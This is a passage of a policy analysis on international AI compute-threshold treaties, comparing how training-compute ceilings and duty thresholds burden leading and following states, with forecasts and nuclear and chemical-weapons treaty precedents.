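These statements are about access, and none was made in response to a particular treaty with a ceiling. We can't tell from them whether India would put its clusters under inspection in exchange for a secure supply of chips. Malaysia's conduct is better evidence on that point, because Malaysia has faced a real demand. It was willing to help enforce controls on American chips, but it objected when it lacked the information to enforce them and when the controls threatened its other investors.

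### Controls without a treaty

Defenders of a threshold treaty can reply that the treaty wouldn't create these burdens. The American chip controls came a year before the first compute threshold, and the United States tightened them again in November 2026 without any treaty to enforce. Belfield makes this argument about his proposed Secure Chips Agreement. The controls already affect the whole world market and have support from both American parties, so critics should compare the agreement with them rather than with free trade in chips.

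This is a good reply to anyone who blames the treaty for controls that already exist. But if a treaty led the United States and China to jointly deny chips to outsiders, the followers would lose an alternative supplier and much of their bargaining power. At present, a country that can't get Nvidia's chips can turn to Huawei, even though Huawei has fewer and weaker ones to sell. CSIS expected American restrictions to push some countries toward China or toward building a modest AI industry together.

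The treaty limits could also be stricter than the American rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies. That rule's threshold is about 47 times higher than the level at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring, and it applies only to certain customers, while their requirement would apply to every owner in a member country.

#### Guaranteed access for countries that comply

A treaty could compensate followers by guaranteeing chips to any country that follows the rules. Belfield's agreement would partly do this by allowing countries that passed the agency's checks to import chips. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join. Both proposals mainly offer permission, and a country allowed to buy chips could still find them sold out or too expensive.

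Without a general guarantee, access to advanced chips can depend on a bilateral deal, as it does for the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026, BIS (2026) gave the Emirati government and approved companies license-free access to these chips, in line with a cooperation agreement the Emirates and the United States had made the year before. Four months later, Malaysia and four other countries faced a new license requirement. Another administration could change the Emirates' terms as quickly as this one changed Malaysia's.

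A dependable guarantee would need published criteria and an independent body to decide who met them, so that an exporter could not withdraw access over an unrelated dispute. It would also need a rule for shortages, because any exporting government will be tempted to put its own companies first, as the American conditions for selling chips to China do. Poor countries would need help with the cost too, since a quota of 50,000 H100s was worth about $1.25 billion when CSIS made its estimate. Some might prefer reserved computing time in a data center abroad, provided that the host could not cut them off.

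Even a generous guarantee would not let members train models above the ceiling. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could use their chips to run existing models and, with approval, to train new ones with up to 10^24 FLOP. That would satisfy a country that mainly wants AI for its hospitals, schools and businesses. It would offer much less to France, where Mistral has already trained models with more than ten times that much compute.

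## Whether a cap on training freezes the leaders' advantage

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, xAI and the French company Mistral could both keep selling the models they have already trained above 10^24 FLOP, but neither could train a successor with as much compute. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, far more than any known French model, so the same ban would preserve xAI's lead.

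A duty threshold doesn't have this effect. Suppose every model above 10^25 FLOP had to pass three months of tests before release. A follower that reached the threshold would lose three months with each model, as the leader does, but could still train as large a model as it could afford. The tests might strain a small company more than a rich one, but they wouldn't bar it from catching up.

A ceiling as high as 10^27 FLOP doesn't freeze the ranking either, because it leaves Chinese developers far more room to grow than American ones. The objection applies to ceilings below the level the leaders have already reached.

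### Three states under one ceiling

Suppose the best model in State A took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the best in State B took 5 × 10^25, and the best in State C took 10^24. Each state is planning a model with ten times the compute of its current best when all three agree to cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP.

State A gives up a planned model of 5 × 10^27 FLOP and has to find other work for its largest clusters. State B gives up a model that would have used as much training compute as State A's current best. State C gives up a model of 10^25 FLOP, which would still have used less compute than the one State B already has. State A cancels the largest project, but the other two lose their main way of catching up.

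Once the ceiling was in force, the best model each state could use would depend on how the treaty treats older models. The table shows the training compute of that model, in FLOP.

| Rule for older models | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models stay in use | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Owners retire models above the ceiling | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Owners share their models with all parties | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |

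If older models stay in use, State A's best model will have been trained with 500 times as much compute as State C's. The difference in ability would be smaller than that, and gains in training efficiency would reduce it further. But State A would stay ahead until new models trained with 10^24 FLOP outperformed its old one.

Retiring the older models would remove this advantage and put most of the burden on State A. Its companies would lose their best products and its government would lose the use of those models, so State A might well refuse to sign. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Inspectors could look instead for the chips needed to run it. Holding that model in memory takes about 25 H100s, which is above the limit of 16 in the MIRI draft, but compressing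 each parameter to one byte reduces the number to 13, which is under the limit.

If State A shared its model, it would keep the model but lose exclusive use of it. But if it handed over the weights, anyone who obtained a copy could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If State A only let the others use the model over the internet, it could cut them off in a dispute.

Treating old and new models differently has a safety rationale. Scher and colleagues point out that better methods and data make models trained with a given amount of compute more capable over time, so a new model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP could be more dangerous than State A's old one. This explains why State C isn't allowed to train its own model at that scale, but it doesn't explain why State C can't use State A's existing model.

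### Existing models in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want to halt dangerous advances while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications". Under their proposal, inspectors would first check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones.

The draft also has a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of a finished model. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, this allows about 41 billion tokens, or roughly a quarter of a percent of the text Meta used to train it. That is enough to teach the model a new task, but leading developers now use far more compute to train their models to reason. State A could therefore improve its best model only slightly. State C could also add 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the compute originally used to train its model, but it would be starting from a much weaker model. The ceiling works only if it applies to the total across successive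 rounds of training, since a developer could otherwise exceed it by adding more rounds.

State A could also use its old model to write practice problems and worked answers, then train a smaller model on them, a method known as distillation. The smaller model could stay below 10^24 FLOP and still be better than anything State C could train from ordinary text. A treaty could reduce this advantage by counting the compute used to generate the training data, as the EU's AI Act does.

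The draft's restrictions on AI research also affect the ranking. Without them, State A could use its strongest model to look for better training methods and pull further ahead while obeying the ceiling.

Leaving existing models in use also rewards anyone who finishes a large run before the cap takes effect. At the speeds assumed earlier in comparing data centers, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 26 days, while Horinger would need about a year. So six months of public negotiation could widen the gap that the treaty would then preserve. Negotiators could avoid this by exempting only models finished before the talks began.

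### The same objection in nuclear talks

Pakistan has made this objection for years about a proposed treaty on fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a ban on producing it for weapons. The United States had already stopped, and Russia, Britain and France announced during the 1990s that they had stopped or would stop. A ban on future production would have had little effect on them because each had a large stock from earlier decades.

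The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a forum of 65 states that decides by consensus, is responsible for the talks. In 1995 its members agreed on a mandate that let them raise the issue of existing stocks but did not promise that the treaty would cover them. In 2009 they adopted a work program that included negotiations, but Pakistan then kept the talks from starting. Its ambassador, Zamir Akram, argued that a ban on future production alone would lock in Pakistan's disadvantage against India. He also objected to a 2008 decision by the main nuclear exporters to open civilian nuclear trade with India. That trade meant India could run its power plants on imported uranium and save its own for weapons.

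Pakistan's proposed solution resembles the retirement of older models. States would move their stocks to civilian use under inspection until the stocks left uninspected were equal, at the lowest possible level. States with large stocks have not accepted this, and there is still no treaty more than thirty years after the General Assembly requested one. Meanwhile, Pakistan has built four reactors at Khushab that produce plutonium for weapons. The delay has helped it enlarge its stock, so it is hard to know whether Pakistan would sign even a treaty that met its objection.

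India had proposed a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, but it objected to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids every party to carry out nuclear test explosions. By 1996, when negotiators finished the text, the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and India only one. France completed its final series in January of that year, and China carried out its last announced test on July 29, six weeks before the General Assembly voted on the treaty.

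India's ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, complained that the ban wasn't comprehensive because states with enough data from past tests could keep improving their weapons through laboratory experiments and computer simulations. State A would have a similar advantage if it trained small models on the output of its old large one. India also wanted the nuclear-weapon states to commit to eliminating their arsenals by a fixed date, which they refused to do.

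India blocked consensus in Geneva, but Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign "this unequal Treaty". In May 1998 India tested again, and Pakistan followed within weeks. India has since kept to a voluntary moratorium but has never signed. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, Russia, China and India.

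In both disputes, a state that rejected the equal rule could keep building what the rule would have banned. This would be harder for a state that rejected an AI ceiling, because it would probably need chips from countries that had accepted it.

### Whether China would accept second place

Chinese reactions to recent American proposals suggest that Beijing would object to a ceiling for the same reason. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress at the leading AI companies. He did not propose a ceiling on compute, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". But he also claimed that coordination would buy time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the plan as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the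 line on export controls".

Many Chinese commentators took this as an attempt to keep China behind. In Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua argues that a leader whose advantage is shrinking naturally wants its competitors to slow down. Huxiu's Chinese-language commentary *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) compares the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side plotted to kill a guest. It warns that if a joint slowdown relied on model tests, compute monitoring and outside verification, existing American industry standards could become the international rules and make it harder for China to catch up.

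A newspaper owned by the Communist Party is unlikely to quote experts who disagree with the government, so its article is better evidence of the official line than of Chinese opinion. But people outside state media share the suspicion. Forlini quotes Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, who called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead".

Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from this resistance in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China will not accept a pacing agreement that makes it permanently second. They propose that the United States "trade throttling for pacing", meaning that it should be ready to use the threat of holding back China's AI development to get an agreement under which both countries slow down. This is a harder line than they took a year and a half earlier, just after DeepSeek released a reasoning model comparable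 to OpenAI's o1. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they called international collaboration the rational American response.

The threat could make China more willing to accept the treaty without any change to its terms. A ceiling that leaves older American models in use would deny China the chance to draw level with the United States, if it expects to do so. But China might prefer a fixed gap if it expects the United States to throttle it and leave it further behind. The agreement could still leave China second, which Goldstein and Salib think it won't accept permanently. To meet their condition, the United States would have to give China a way to close the gap, for instance by sharing older models or relaxing chip controls. The threat could also confirm what Chinese critics already believe about American motives.

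Effective Altruism Forum user alesziegler also doubts that either country would accept a subordinate position, and thinks any deal to stop would need an equal ceiling on both countries' capabilities. Unlike an equal ceiling on training, this would require State A in the example to retire its older models or let the others reach the same level.

### Conditions for raising the ceiling

A cap that ended after a few years would be less of a threat to followers than a permanent one. Scher and colleagues want their cap to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

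*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines when and how such a limit should end. Finke assumes a ceiling similar to the one in the MIRI draft, with China and the members of NATO as parties and American models about seven months ahead of China's. Finke reviewed eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

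Finke judges the possible conditions by whether they track the risk, whether the parties can tell when a condition is met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether similar conditions have worked before. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the date could arrive before AI is safe. Approval by a council of experts might track the risk better, but governments could disagree with the council and might not want to be bound by its decision.

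Finke recommends combining a fixed period with a later review. The parties would set up a new organization at the start, and when the period ended, that organization would specify the conditions for safely resuming development. Its membership would matter a great deal to followers, because an organization run by the United States and China could keep the ceiling in place after other states thought it had served its purpose.

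An expiry date alone would do little to close the gap. Suppose the ceiling in the example ended after five years. State A would still have its old model and the largest clusters, so it could start its postponed run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP at once. State C would have to build new clusters before it could match even State B's old model. Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the wait to prepare for a burst of training. The richest developers could prepare the most, so the gap might grow afterwards.

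Finke also envisions raising the ceiling in steps, which would help followers more. If it rose from 10^24 to 10^25 and then to 10^26 FLOP, State C could increase its largest run a hundredfold before anyone could exceed the compute used for State A's old model. State A could train new models at those sizes too, but its old model would have used only five times as much compute as State C's best, instead of 500 times. If State C couldn't get the chips, however, each step would mainly benefit the states that already had them.

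Finke would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and Finke wants the parties to have enough time "to stay ahead" of the newcomer. Every party would have the same right to withdraw, but it would most help a party that already had large clusters. State A could start a larger run when the notice period ended, while State C would gain little by leaving.

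### Whether the gap would grow without a ceiling

The objection that a cap freezes the ranking assumes that followers would otherwise catch up. If the leaders were pulling away, a ceiling would stop the gap from growing. Suppose that without a treaty State A trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP and State C trained one with 3 × 10^24. State C would have a better model than the ceiling allows, but State A's advantage in compute would have grown from 500 times to almost 1,700 times. A defense ministry in State C might prefer the ceiling because it limits State A's lead, while a hospital there might prefer the better model.

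Hardware figures suggest that the United States is pulling away from China. In congressional testimony in June 2026, published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. His comparison covers only Huawei's production, so it leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle.

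Test results suggest that the American lead is small. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* found that several Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year scored within a few percent of the leading American ones. Qi cites a 2026 Stanford report that put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent. These comparisons may understate the American lead because they leave out unreleased models. A difference of a few percent can also hide a larger gap in ability when both models score near the maximum on a test.

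Past results may be a poor guide if AI has begun to speed up its own development. Amodei wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. If better models speed up the development of their successors, the leader's advantage could grow with each generation. A cap would then protect followers, as long as the leader could not use its older models to get around the limits on research.

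Some American critics expect a slowdown to benefit China instead. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that China knows it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. Like McBride and Thierer's warning about rivals racing ahead, this argument assumes that China stays outside the agreement or cheats. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks people who fear that a slower United States would let China win misread Beijing's capabilities.

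An unrestricted race could also end with one country permanently ahead. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on games in which participants played governments and AI companies. Efforts to make AI safe often failed near the end because states that were behind feared a rival was about to make its dominance permanent and started a conflict. Players risk much less than real governments, so this is weak evidence about what China would do. But it suggests that states that are behind could find the end of a race as threatening as a cap that kept them second.

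Without a ceiling, a state like C, with few chips and no developer near the frontier, would probably fall further behind. Giving up larger training runs might therefore be worthwhile in exchange for reliable access to the leaders' older models. China has more reason to refuse because its best models are already close to the American ones, and a ceiling that left the American models in use would take away its chance to move ahead by training larger ones.

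## How the burden moves as computing gets cheaper

By published estimates, South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers only American models. As computation gets cheaper, the threshold could cover French and Chinese models too in a few years, without any change to the law. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that, over the long run, the amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times each year. At that rate, if a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million today, the same run will cost about $13 million in five years, an amount many more companies can afford.

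### Forecasts of the number of models above a threshold

Epoch AI based its 2025 forecast on six inputs. Three determine the size of each year's largest training run: hardware spending, computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. The other three determine how many models come close to that size: the number of notable models released each year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and how compute has been spread across models since 2010. Epoch AI then randomly sampled models from the resulting distribution and counted those above each threshold.

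The forecast covers three scenarios. The median scenario continues past trends, with the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative one, investment levels off after companies finish the clusters they are already building. The aggressive one assumes AI makes a lot of money for many developers.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
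|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a similar forecast with a different method, projecting the world's total AI computing and dividing it among models of different sizes. Their median forecast was 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 (90 percent range, 12 to 38) and 81 by the end of 2028. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the medians for the same dates were 77 and 165.

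Only three models have recent published estimates above 10^26 FLOP, fewer than even the low ends of these forecasts. This doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong, because most of the leading models of 2026 have no estimate. But the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary is still that of Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing 4.6-fold a year since then, it would now be about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

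Developers may have kept larger runs secret, but they also had reasons not to attempt them. Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter article, notes that models had become more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If this continues, the followers will have less reason to train huge models, which will slow the spread of thresholds to them. But followers that do train huge models will be closer to the leaders, which will speed it up.

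Both forecasts count models rather than countries. In the aggressive scenario, developers from many states could operate near the frontier. In the conservative one, only one or two developers keep up the investment, so a large share of the additional models could come from companies already above the threshold.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

Suppose a follower's largest training run so far used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as Epoch AI estimates for Mistral Large 2. To reach a fixed threshold of 10^26, it would need a run five times as large. If its largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, it reaches the threshold in log 5 / log 4.6, or about 1.05 years. If they only double each year, it takes log 5 / log 2, or about 2.3 years. Slower growth delays the duties, but they eventually apply.

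Suppose instead that the threshold moves, and the law covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Assume the largest run starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and grows 4.6-fold a year. All figures in the table are in FLOP.

| | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 5 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 4.9 × 10^28 |
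| Moving threshold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 4.9 × 10^27 |
| Follower growing 4.6-fold a year | 2 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| Follower doubling each year | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

Neither follower reaches the moving threshold, because the first stays at 40 percent of it and the second falls further behind every year. A follower is covered only if its runs grow faster than the frontier's. If they grew sixfold a year, it would cross the threshold after about three and a half years.

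So a moving threshold keeps the duties on the leaders, but it also lets others train models that regulators once considered dangerous. After two years, the faster follower is training with 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, almost as much as Grok 4, and has no duties. Its model would probably be more capable than Grok 4, since training methods will have improved. If a model of that size needed safety tests when an American company trained it, a government would have to explain why a later, more capable one doesn't.

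One possible explanation is that some models are dangerous because they are the first to have an ability. A model that is unusually good at finding security flaws is most dangerous before software companies have anything like it. Two years later, they may have used similar models to repair the flaws. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes the related argument that careful work at the frontier can give people time to prepare defenses before an ability spreads. This is less convincing for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus doesn't become safe when other models can do it too. Kumar and Manning leave the choice open for this reason, writing that it depends partly on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

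Kumar and Manning call their version a "frontier-connected" threshold. A regulator would look up the largest existing model and, for the next three months, apply the duties to every new model with at least a tenth of its compute. They expect this to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, though their 90 percent ranges run from 6 to 35. The number covered by a fixed threshold grows by a larger amount each year, which is a problem for a regulator whose staff doesn't grow with it.

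One weakness of a moving threshold is that one company's spending changes the rule for all the others. A threshold set at a tenth of Grok 4's compute would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a little below the estimate for GPT-5. If xAI then trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26, and OpenAI could train another model the size of GPT-5 without any duties. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run. If a leading developer hides a bigger one, the threshold stays too low and covers followers the rule was meant to exempt.

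This design suits only duty thresholds. A ceiling can't follow the largest training run upward, because the ceiling limits how large that run can be.

### The EU's power to move its threshold

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the EU's threshold without passing a new law. According to the Commission's *QA Commissione UE General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it may adjust the number or add further thresholds so that the rule "continues to single out the most advanced models". Officials have to decide when to make these changes, so the threshold does not follow the frontier automatically.

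The European Commission has been slow to update the AI Act's compute threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, based on an internal note, that the year's priorities included a review of the threshold. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

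Raising the threshold to 10^26 would free Mistral and Alibaba from the automatic duties and keep the EU's attention on the largest developers. But it would also strengthen the complaint that European rules single out American companies. DeepSeek and other followers are close to crossing 10^25, so leaving the threshold there would gradually weaken that complaint by putting more work on smaller companies, including European ones.

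The Commission could avoid this choice by using its power to add a second threshold. Developers above 10^25 might only have to report their models and run basic tests, while those near the frontier would have the full set of duties. Kumar and Manning also suggest making duties more proportionate for less risky models, as an alternative to excluding them.

### Why the limits in a treaty would have to fall

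Regulators may want to raise the compute threshold that triggers duties as training runs grow, but a treaty meant to prevent a dangerous ability has to lower its compute limits as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and they point out that the minimum size of cluster that needs monitoring must fall at the same rate.

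To guard against the same ability, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would therefore have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. By the conversion used earlier for the Diffusion Rule, 16 H100s equal about four of Nvidia's GB300s, so after one year an owner with two GB300s would be over the limit. The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 in two years.

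A limit of two chips would cover a small firm with one server or a researcher with an expensive workstation, even in countries with almost no AI developers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the same institute as the draft treaty, predicts that control through compute will eventually become infeasible if progress continues, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

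Inspectors would lose track of the clusters well before then. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what a data center looks like from outside at different sizes:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer can see | Data centers of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
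| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts include data centers that do no AI work, which inspectors would have to rule out, but leave out ordinary buildings with similar power use. At 100 kilowatts, there are millions of those buildings. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s today, and the number needed falls threefold a year, 100 will be enough a little over four years from now. Inspectors would then have to visit sites in nearly every country instead of watching a few hundred large ones.

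#### Restricting research instead

The draft treaty restricts AI research mainly to keep the compute limits from falling. This moves much of the burden from chip owners to researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, and many of them probably work in the leading states. A successful restriction would therefore keep more of the burden on those states and spare small chip owners elsewhere.

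But it would have to be almost completely effective, because progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A similar discovery in a country outside the treaty could suddenly make the treaty's limits too high, and a member government could do the same research in secret.

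### How fast the compute requirement is falling

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The study covered only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. More recent estimates are mostly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold. Epoch AI's newsletter article, which includes later stages of training, gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50.

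MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest rates. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The slope shows how fast the compute needed fell. The median slope across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected around 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

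| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a given ability | Limit of 16 H100s after one year | Time until the limit is below one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 5.3 | 2.5 years |
| Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 6-fold | 2.7 | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.6 | 1.2 years |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 0.8 | 11 months |

The higher rates would make the cluster limit nearly useless within about a year, but they rest on weak data. Each of MIRI's lines depends on a few models, and an inefficient one at the start makes the improvement look much faster. If the first model to reach some level used an enormous amount of compute, the next one to reach it will seem like a breakthrough even if it uses ordinary methods. According to Epoch AI's article, the same approach has occasionally produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

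The cost of running models has fallen more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of getting the same test score from an open model by a factor of about three each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses this rate, with a 90 percent range from about 1.5 to 6.8. A model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train, so this rate can't be used to check the training estimates.

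There is also evidence that algorithmic progress helps small clusters less than large ones. *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared a modern transformer with an older network design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP makes it more than 20,000 times as efficient, but that is a very long extrapolation, since none of the experiments went above 10^18 FLOP. If improvements do mainly help large runs, the leaders would get most of the benefit, someone with 16 chips would gain less each year than the average suggests, and the cluster limit could fall more slowly.

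Together, the estimates suggest that threefold a year is a cautious assumption rather than a likely one. A treaty designed around it would probably cover small chip owners sooner than its drafters planned.

### What training compute misses

Training compute predicted a model's ability better when developers improved models mainly by training larger ones on more text. Two other methods have since become important, and each helps different states.

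The first is to run a model longer on each answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. If it generates 100,000 reasoning tokens before answering instead of 1,000, the answer takes a hundred times as much computation and may be much better, but the model's training compute stays the same. A billion such answers would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. None of the compute thresholds in the laws include this computation.

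A model kept below a threshold can make up some of the difference by using more computing power when customers run it. This mostly eases the burden on the leading states, above all the United States, because they have most of the chips. The capacity to do this is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold. Under a ceiling that leaves existing models in use, two states could have the same model, but the one with more chips would still get better answers from it.

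The second method is distillation. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, a small language model called DistilBERT learned from a larger "teacher" model, keeping 97 percent of the teacher's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Counting the compute used to generate the training text, as the EU does, makes little difference. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters can generate a trillion tokens for about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fiftieth of the EU's threshold, even if training the teacher took a thousand times as much.

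Distillation mostly eases the burden on followers, who can use it to get close to the leaders' abilities without crossing a threshold. But they need access to a strong model, and a leading developer can refuse to serve them. A follower can also distill a model and then run it for longer, as far as its chips allow.

Regulators who want to cover these models will need to look at more than training compute, which could bring some of the burden back. Barnett argues that if models become dangerous through the computation they use when answering, governments may have to monitor how people run them. If dangerous use takes a lot of computation, it may only be possible on large clusters that inspectors already watch, and the burden would stay with their owners. But a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on just a few. If it were dangerous even when run on so few, Barnett thinks governments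 would have to monitor small clusters everywhere.

The EU can already apply its own duties without a compute threshold, because the Commission can classify a model as one of the most advanced based on its number of users, how easily it scales, or the tools it can use. Counting users would put the duties back on the largest American services, whatever their training compute.

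## What earlier treaties show about equal rules and unequal burdens

No treaty with a compute threshold is in force, but two older agreements raised the same questions about fairness. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same rules for all its members but has cost some of them far more than others. In nuclear safeguards, the United States and Britain volunteered for inspections because other countries had complained of unfair treatment.

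Some governments in these disputes objected to duties, such as accepting inspections or paying to destroy weapons. Others objected that fellow members refused to sell them technology, or that a few states made the decisions. A concession on one of these complaints may do nothing to resolve the others.

### Destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and none of its 193 members may make, keep or use chemical weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, lets some members keep nuclear weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the convention's inspections.

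Most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had no chemical weapons to destroy. Eight declared about 72,300 tonnes in the two main categories, according to the OPCW (2025). Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. Each owner had to pay for destroying its own stock, which cost the United States around $40 billion. Russia finished in 2017, with some foreign help, and the United States in July 2023, more than a decade after the final deadline.

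The same ban therefore burdened two of the strongest states far more than anyone else and took away their advantage. An AI treaty would have the same effects if it made owners retire models above the ceiling. The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave those models in use, so the convention's success in getting rid of stockpiles is weak evidence of whether followers would find that draft fair.

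China and Japan are still in dispute over chemical weapons that Japan left in China at the end of the Second World War and has to destroy. By the end of 2024, Japan had destroyed about 77 percent of the roughly 154,000 items declared. In its *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025), China complains that the work has missed its deadline four times. China objects that Japan has been slow to carry out its duty, and a rule that gave Japan heavier duties wouldn't fix that.

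### Thresholds for the chemical industry

Many chemicals that can be used in weapons also have ordinary uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention can't simply ban them. It sorts the most worrying ones into three lists, called schedules, and covers many other organic chemicals in a separate class. For most of these chemicals, a plant has to declare its activities above one quantity and accept routine inspections above a larger one. The treaty text published by the OPCW gives the declaration levels, and *Thresholds*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), lists the inspection levels.

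| Class of chemical | Example | Declaration level per year | Inspection level per year | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their closest relatives | Sarin | 100 grams for research or medicine | All declared sites | 28 in 24 states | 11 |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 229 in 24 states | 42 |
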